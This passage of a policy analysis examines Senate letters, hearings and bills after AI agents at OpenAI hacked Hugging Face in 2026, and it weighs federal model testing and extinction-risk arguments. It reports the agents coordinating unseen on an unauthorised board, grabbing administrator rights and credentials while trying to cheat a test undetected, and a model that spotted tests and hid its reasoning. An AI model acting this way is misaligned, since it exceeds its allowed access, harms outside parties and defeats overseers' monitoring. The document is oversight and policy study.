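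Less is public about the breach. On 21 July, the day after it found its link to Hugging Face, OpenAI said that the committee was overseeing its review and receiving regular briefings on new security controls. The committee therefore knew about the breach almost as soon as OpenAI's investigators did. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the message board or the unauthorised internet access in May and June. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required", as Not For Private Gain noted. Nothing public shows that the committee heard of that advice. The committee's part in the work with METR and Redwood is also unclear.

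Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job with the resources it has. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they must supervise decisions they share responsibility for. OpenAI may have provided staff without announcing it, but it could easily disclose this.

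On 9 September, the date of Blumenthal's letter, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment therefore appears to meet a requirement that, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter sit only on the nonprofit board. In his government job, he is to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

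Christiano has expertise that would help the committee judge a case like Astra's, but he joined six days after the release. Blumenthal did not ask whether the committee had seen the monitorability results before the release or had considered a delay. The committee had the power to stop the launch, so its answer would be more informative about the board's oversight than a list of rejected recommendations.

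## Federal access to models in Van Hollen's letter

Chris Van Hollen shared Blumenthal's worry about GPT-6 Astra. On 10 September he called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess the safety and risks of OpenAI's models, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. He cited the attack on Hugging Face.

### What Van Hollen asked for

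The letter seems to have been mainly about Astra. Van Hollen's office announced in a press release, republished by Targeted News Service, that he was pressing Altman on "Alarming New AI Model Claims" and wanted answers about the safety of the newly released model.

Jiemian News (2026), in *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, gave a fuller account. Van Hollen pointed out that OpenAI called Astra one of its safest models, although its chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessors' and tests had shown it could carry out cyberattacks. He asked OpenAI to explain publicly what risk standard it had applied when approving the release, and whether it had evaluated Astra with American government agencies. He also asked whether there had been similar incidents since the breach and the episode on the German wiki. OpenAI was to send technical information to the National Institute of Standards and Technology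 (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

Altman had until 17 September to reply, a week before Blumenthal's deadline and two weeks before Hawley's. In the Associated Press story, "immediately" applies to the agencies' access.

Van Hollen also wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that they were monitorable enough to be safe. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal is reported to have made so strong a demand. There is no agreed threshold for monitorability, so OpenAI and Van Hollen could read the same test results and disagree about whether Astra had passed. A letter from an individual senator also gave him no way to settle such a disagreement.

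In late September OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Van Hollen's office noted on 29 September that the decision came after his letter, according to Targeted News Service. There is no public evidence that the letter influenced OpenAI, and he had complained about a different model.

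### Briefings, records and tests

"Access" to an AI company can mean different things. The least demanding form is a briefing, in which the company explains an incident and officials ask questions. Officials learn only what the company knows and chooses to tell them. Ogles (2026), with Ramirez, requested a briefing on 31 July.

Records let officials check the company's account. Casar asked for the breach logs, which OpenAI did not release. For a model like Astra, useful records would include full test results, unedited chains of thought and reports of incidents inside the company.

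Officials who can run the model can also look for problems the company never tested for. The UK's AI Security Institute had this kind of access to Astra when it found the model attacking outside targets in simulated hacking tasks. An agency limited to OpenAI's records would not have learned this unless OpenAI had run a similar test.

Van Hollen's request, as reported, covers records. Neither news account mentions handing over a model or letting officials run one. Read broadly, "information that would allow them to assess" the models could include testing, since an agency might reasonably say that it cannot assess a model it cannot run. Van Hollen also asked whether agencies had evaluated Astra, which shows that he was interested in testing but is a smaller request than asking for tests.

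Asking for records made sense after the breach, because the worst behaviour in July happened inside OpenAI over several days and involved hundreds of agents. An outside agency would struggle to recreate that in its own tests, but it could read about it in the records.

### From the 2024 letter to Executive Order 14409

Senators had asked OpenAI about government testing two years earlier. On 22 July 2024, four Democrats and Angus King, an independent who sits with them, sent Altman 12 questions, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). Most were about safety commitments, security and employees' freedom to raise concerns. The ninth asked whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next foundation model (a major general-purpose model) before release. The senators argued that weaknesses in OpenAI's systems were a public matter because the company was working with national security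 agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure.

OpenAI made roughly that commitment within six weeks. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, access to major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. That year its testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The agreements were voluntary, and a company could leave them.

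President Trump added a second voluntary arrangement on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409. It lets the government review the most advanced models before release if the developer agrees. Trump also directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking ability, according to *CAISI Letter* (2026), published by Senator Budd's office. That means a secret set of standard tests that officials can use to compare models.

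CAISI and CISA have different uses for what they learn. CAISI tests models and develops testing methods. CISA defends civilian government networks and advises the companies that run power grids, water systems and other infrastructure, so it would mainly want to know what attacks to prepare for. It would need detailed information about warnings such as Astra's "critical" rating for hacking ability. Neither agency has a general power to make an AI developer hand over a model.

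The government seems to have looked at Astra. Before the release, Altman called the administration's voluntary review of the model a "productive process", according to a summary in AInauten's *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. The remark partly answers Van Hollen's question about evaluations, but it doesn't include what officials tested or found.

### How voluntary the review was

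Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch off both models for everyone within hours. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow way to bypass the models' safeguards. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Five Democratic senators described these events in a letter of 3 August to the administration, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

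On 26 June, while that dispute continued, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Reuters reported that it limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and gave the authorities their details. Even if the request was polite, OpenAI had good reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost two products overnight.

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face about two weeks later. By then some OpenAI employees had known for a month that agents were using an unauthorised message board. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the officials discussing the release, and Casar's question about what OpenAI had told government agencies was still unanswered in September. If officials did not know, they were judging the model without some of the most relevant evidence. That possibility supports Van Hollen's request better than anything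 in the reports of his letter.

The five senators instead called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", and most of their nine questions were about when the government could cut off customers' access to a model. They feared that businesses would turn to Chinese models if they could lose access to American ones without notice. They noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the breach because American models refused to help. They wanted Congress to write a public framework into law, and in the meantime they asked which officials were responsible for evaluating models and how a company could contest a decision.

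Kirsten Gillibrand of New York led that letter, and her office announced it the next day in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Mark Warner of Virginia signed both it and the 2024 letter. Van Hollen signed neither, so his request continues an argument among Senate Democrats but is not the next step in a coordinated campaign. The 2024 signatories wanted a promise from the company, while Gillibrand's group wanted rules for the government. Like the 2024 signatories, Van Hollen wrote to the company, but he asked it to give model access to agencies whose procedures his colleagues had just called opaque.

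The White House had still not published those procedures when he wrote, although it had shown its review framework to selected technology companies in August. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release, Semafor reported, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has supported government testing as long as officials do not decide which models it may release. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June Altman urged lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and fund testing by the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 later that month, it said that this sort of government access process should not "become the long-term default", according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. It described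 the delay as a temporary step while it worked with Washington on a broader framework.

On 9 September, the day before Van Hollen's letter, OpenAI called for binding national rules. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). He wanted the rules to depend on what a model can do. OpenAI asked Congress to act before adjourning, and its proposals included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026).

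The last item is hard to reconcile with what Altman said in June. A gate before release could mean only that a developer must complete certain evaluations and report the results, which would be consistent with his opposition to approvals. But some models will do badly on the evaluations, and someone will have to decide whether they can be released. The gate is a form of government approval if an official makes that decision, and a duty to test and report if the developer does.

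The word "national" also matters because a federal rule that replaced stricter state laws could leave OpenAI with fewer obligations in some states. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies which voluntarily shared their models with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. Legislators would need to settle whether a federal rule would replace state laws before they could tell how much the September proposal added.

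OpenAI did not need a new law to do what Van Hollen asked. It could have sent the three agencies its records on Astra that week, and it may have done so privately. OpenAI did not mention the agencies in its public statement on the senators' inquiries.

### Whether Congress should make access compulsory

Under a voluntary system, the company being examined can decide which records to share and when to stop. It also has a commercial reason to share less, since a developer that waits for government tests may lose customers to one that does not. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage by applying to every developer of comparable models. Agencies know things about foreign hackers' methods and targets that private auditors do not, so they may recognise a danger in a test result that METR or OpenAI would miss.

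The events of June are another argument for a statute. The government could already put heavy pressure on AI companies, but it did so case by case and mostly out of public view. A statute could limit both what officials may demand and what companies may withhold, and companies might reasonably prefer that to a sudden export order.

Compulsory records also have a precedent in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A later president could also revoke any new order, which is a good reason to prefer legislation.

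Secrecy is a serious objection. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House in June about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The tests for hacking ability are also classified, so an agency could learn that a model was dangerous without the model's users finding out. Some secrecy is justified, but Congress could require agencies to publish which models they tested, for what, and whether they found a serious problem.

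Agencies may also lack the staff to use what they receive. Even METR and Redwood had to use an AI model to get through their records of the breach. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, while the British government started its own institute with £100 million. Altman's request for more testing money was therefore fair, whatever his motives. Britain's results on Astra suggest that a government can do this work well if it pays for it.

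The objection about delay applies most to requiring approval before a release and least to requiring records. OpenAI could send an agency its test results without postponing a release. Testing by officials would take longer, but Congress could limit it to a fixed number of weeks, after which the company could go ahead. Only a power to refuse permission could hold up a model indefinitely. Without that power, officials might find a grave problem and have to either let the release go ahead or use export controls again.

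On balance, the case for compulsory records is strong, and the case for compulsory testing is nearly as strong if Congress funds it. The case for approvals is harder to judge because it depends on how much one trusts officials to assess models quickly and without political favour.

Like Blumenthal and Hawley's bill, any of these rules would not cover the research model behind the breach if it applied only to models headed for release. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, came closer to addressing that problem in an October letter to the Trump administration. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that they urged it to mandate safety standards and independent testing, and wanted agencies to test more rigorously whether models try to escape their test environments. Agencies could also run such tests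 on a company's internal models, but only if the company first told them those models exist.

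## Existential risk as the reported motive

In a story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press described the senators questioning OpenAI as lawmakers "worried about the existential risk posed by new artificial intelligence products". Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The description fits Hawley, who raised extinction himself, but not Blumenthal's letter, and little evidence supports it for Van Hollen.

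### What each senator wrote

Kapko reported that Hawley told Altman he would investigate the hack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". The Associated Press used nearly the same words, so it probably took the phrase from Hawley and extended it to Van Hollen. Its story did not mention Blumenthal.

According to Axios, Hawley also wrote that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reports that he opened his investigation in light of such concerns. Those concerns may not have been his original reason, since the first of the warnings appeared on 8 September and his letter is dated the 9th. His staff is unlikely to have drafted 16 questions and a long list of documents in a day, so he was more likely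 already preparing an inquiry into the breach and added the warnings when they came out.

His questions also suggest this, since they were about the breach and OpenAI's response to it. The future danger he described was agents hacking infrastructure, and he asked who would be liable. Such attacks could kill many people, but he probably didn't have extinction in mind, because liability law could not remedy it.

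Blumenthal never mentions extinction or existential risk in his letter. He writes of "serious alarm" and of changes that could harm public safety, and the rest of the letter is about concealment, audit and agents escaping containment. He knew the argument about extinction, because at a 2023 Senate hearing he had quoted Altman's own words to him, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He did not need that argument in 2026, because the hack and OpenAI's silence about the German wiki were enough to justify asking for an audit.

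Van Hollen's reported requests concern GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, its hacking ability and any incidents like the breach. He could have made them without believing that AI could cause extinction, but his demand that OpenAI withdraw models it could not show to be monitorable suggests that he took loss of control seriously.

The Associated Press came closer to identifying a shared motive later in the same sentence, where it mentioned the technology's "potential to elude human control", which worried all three senators.

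### The warnings from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares in the company. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

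He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

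Hubinger also said that he considered the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This qualification matters for Hawley's letter because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on the kind of model Hubinger considered low-risk, but no report of the letter suggests that Hawley included the qualification.

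The third researcher was Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on overseeing AI models. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad in the next few years, and that more senior employees were more concerned.

Hawley correctly counted three researchers but presented one person's estimate as a finding shared by all of them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also counted three, while Kapko named only Coxon and Hubinger. In the posts Axios quoted, only Hubinger gave a probability, and Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, also identified him as the source of the 10% figure. This matters because three researchers who had separately arrived at the same figure would be better evidence than one researcher with two colleagues who shared his alarm.

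Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI, the figure rose to 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the answers are best treated as rough impressions. The survey questions also had no deadline, while Hubinger was talking about a single decade, which makes him considerably more pessimistic than the typical respondent.

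His view is not unusual among prominent figures in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. According to the same article, a figure like 10% can express enormous uncertainty about a new technology inside an AI company, but most people would hear it as the failure rate of an aeroplane.

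Critics suspected that the warnings were marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and saying that its product might end the world makes it sound powerful. That motive does not explain Coxon's warning well, because he gave up his shares to speak. Some members of Congress had other doubts. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility.

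### What the breach is evidence for

Press coverage that week often moved from the breach to human extinction within a few lines. Fortune (2026), for example, reported Coxon's resignation and then that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of tests over the summer. The connection was fair, since Marks had made it himself, but it combined four concerns that the breach supports to very different degrees.

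| Concern | Evidence from the breach | Senators who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Direct: agents broke into a company and copied private data | All three |
| Loss of control over agents | Direct, but only for a temporary loss | All three |
| Corporate concealment | Little: the evidence comes from what OpenAI disclosed afterwards | Blumenthal, and Hawley over redactions |
| Human extinction | Indirect: it depends on what future AI systems are like | Hawley |

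The breach was unusual because humans lost control of the AI agents involved. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, noted in its newsletter that the agents had been cooperating largely unnoticed since May. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Human hackers could have done similar damage to Hugging Face, but the obvious response then would have been better security.

OpenAI lost control mainly in the sense that nobody was watching closely enough. Staff could stop the agents once they understood what was happening, and nothing public suggests that the agents could have prevented this. Extinction would become a realistic danger only if people could not stop an AI system even after noticing what it was doing.

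### From the breach to extinction

Anyone who treats the breach as a sign of extinction risk needs an argument roughly like this:

1. In July, AI agents did harmful things that nobody had asked for and that many of them recognised as outside their task.
2. Developers have no reliable way to prevent such behaviour.
3. AI systems will take over most AI research and produce systems far more capable than people.
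4. Those systems will still have aims that people did not intend, and people will fail to notice or correct this in time.
5. The systems will take control permanently, and most or all people will die as a result.

The METR and Redwood review established the first step. The second also has good support. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence. The third is a forecast, but it is becoming more plausible. According to Liu, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September that leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

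The breach gives some support to the fifth step, which may sound the most far-fetched. The agents were only trying to get through a test without being caught cheating, but they acquired administrator rights and other people's credentials because these were useful. A much more capable system might seize far more power for an equally trivial goal, without any malice. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee that week, wrote that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die".

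The fourth step is the weakest. The habits behind the breach came partly from how OpenAI had trained the research model, and a developer can change its training methods. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, behaved much better in most of OpenAI's tests. Nolan reported that executives at both companies say more powerful models generally follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. If that trend continues, these habits could fade before AI becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone.

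Astra's good results are less reassuring than they look, because it more often recognised that it was being tested and wrote down less of its reasoning. A superintelligent system could also behave well until it no longer had to. Nobody has a plan yet, but someone may still find one. Christiano's own warning was conditional on companies building superintelligence "without more robust alignment".

An argument with a doubtful step can still justify concern. If someone accepts the first two steps and gives each of the other three a 50% chance, assuming the steps before it are true, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. These odds are only an illustration, but they show how a person could reach a figure like Hubinger's without being confident in any of the last three steps.

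They also help show how much the breach should change people's minds. The breach is evidence mainly for the first two steps, which many safety researchers already accepted, so it should raise their estimates only slightly. A senator who had thought of disobedient AI as science fiction could reasonably change his mind much more.

### Bills to ban, pause or shut down AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar drew the most drastic conclusion. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, before Coxon's resignation and the senators' letters, and unveiled the legislation on 23 September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The announcement, Sen. Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the breach at length. It sets out these main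 provisions:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands;
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models;
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
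- an American policy of seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

Because the bill covers development as well as deployment, it could have applied to an internal model like the one that led the attack. Defining what the bill bans is difficult because AI already surpasses people at many tasks, and "human intelligence" is not a single quantity that a regulator can measure. If the bill instead banned specific abilities, such as evading shutdown, regulators could test for them more easily.

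In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to build a way for humans to shut down any AI system. The bill would probably have done little to prevent the breach. OpenAI could already switch its agents off, but it did not do so in time because the people in charge did not understand what the agents were doing. A kill switch would matter more against a system that resisted being turned off, if the switch still worked. Moran also warned that "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking, so his support for a kill switch did not imply support for a pause.

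*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal jointly asked congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their bill to evaluate advanced AI. The senators wrote that swarms of rogue agents had shown they could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure" and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. They agreed fully on these points despite the differences between their letters to OpenAI, and they did not make extinction their main argument for legislation either.

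Other senators were worried about a different risk. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). That describes people misusing AI to make weapons, and a law about such misuse could do little about uncontrolled agents.

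Gold's sources thought this bill was the only one with a chance before 2027. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. House Speaker Mike Johnson had no plans to act before the election, and President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

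### The briefing of 16 September

Sanders also invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September about what he called the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". Axios' *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (2026) first reported the plan. The speakers were to be Hinton; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the breach. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, they had one hour, and the topics included a pause in AI development.

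No AI company was due to speak, unlike at the Senate's 2023 forums, where executives told senators which rules they could accept. Senators could question someone who knew the evidence from July without a company controlling how it was presented, but none of the announced speakers was likely to argue that extinction was a remote possibility. No account of what the senators said or concluded appears to be public.

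### Whether slowing down would favour China

At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, three senators discussed the most common objection to a pause, that China might not pause too. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted to strengthen safeguards while development continued, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

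Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that. He asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its own society. The disagreement did not follow party lines, since Peters's view was closer to Ernst's than to Gallego's.

Gallego made a good point about control but did not fully answer Ernst. The Chinese government has strong reasons to keep agents from acting on their own, but it could still develop more capable models as fast as possible. It might restrict what the public can use while its companies and armed forces carry on. His argument shows that China might accept rules on containing agents, which is less than a pause.

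The strength of the China objection also depends on which danger is meant. If the worry is cyberattacks, Ernst's objection is strong, because a country that stops developing AI could fall behind in both attack and defence. If the worry is a superintelligence that nobody can control, building it first would not help, because Americans would die along with everyone else. An American pause would not remove that danger while China continued, but it could allow more time for research and negotiation. Sanders and Casar's bill therefore calls for international agreements, though each country would need a way to check that the other was not secretly training more powerful models.
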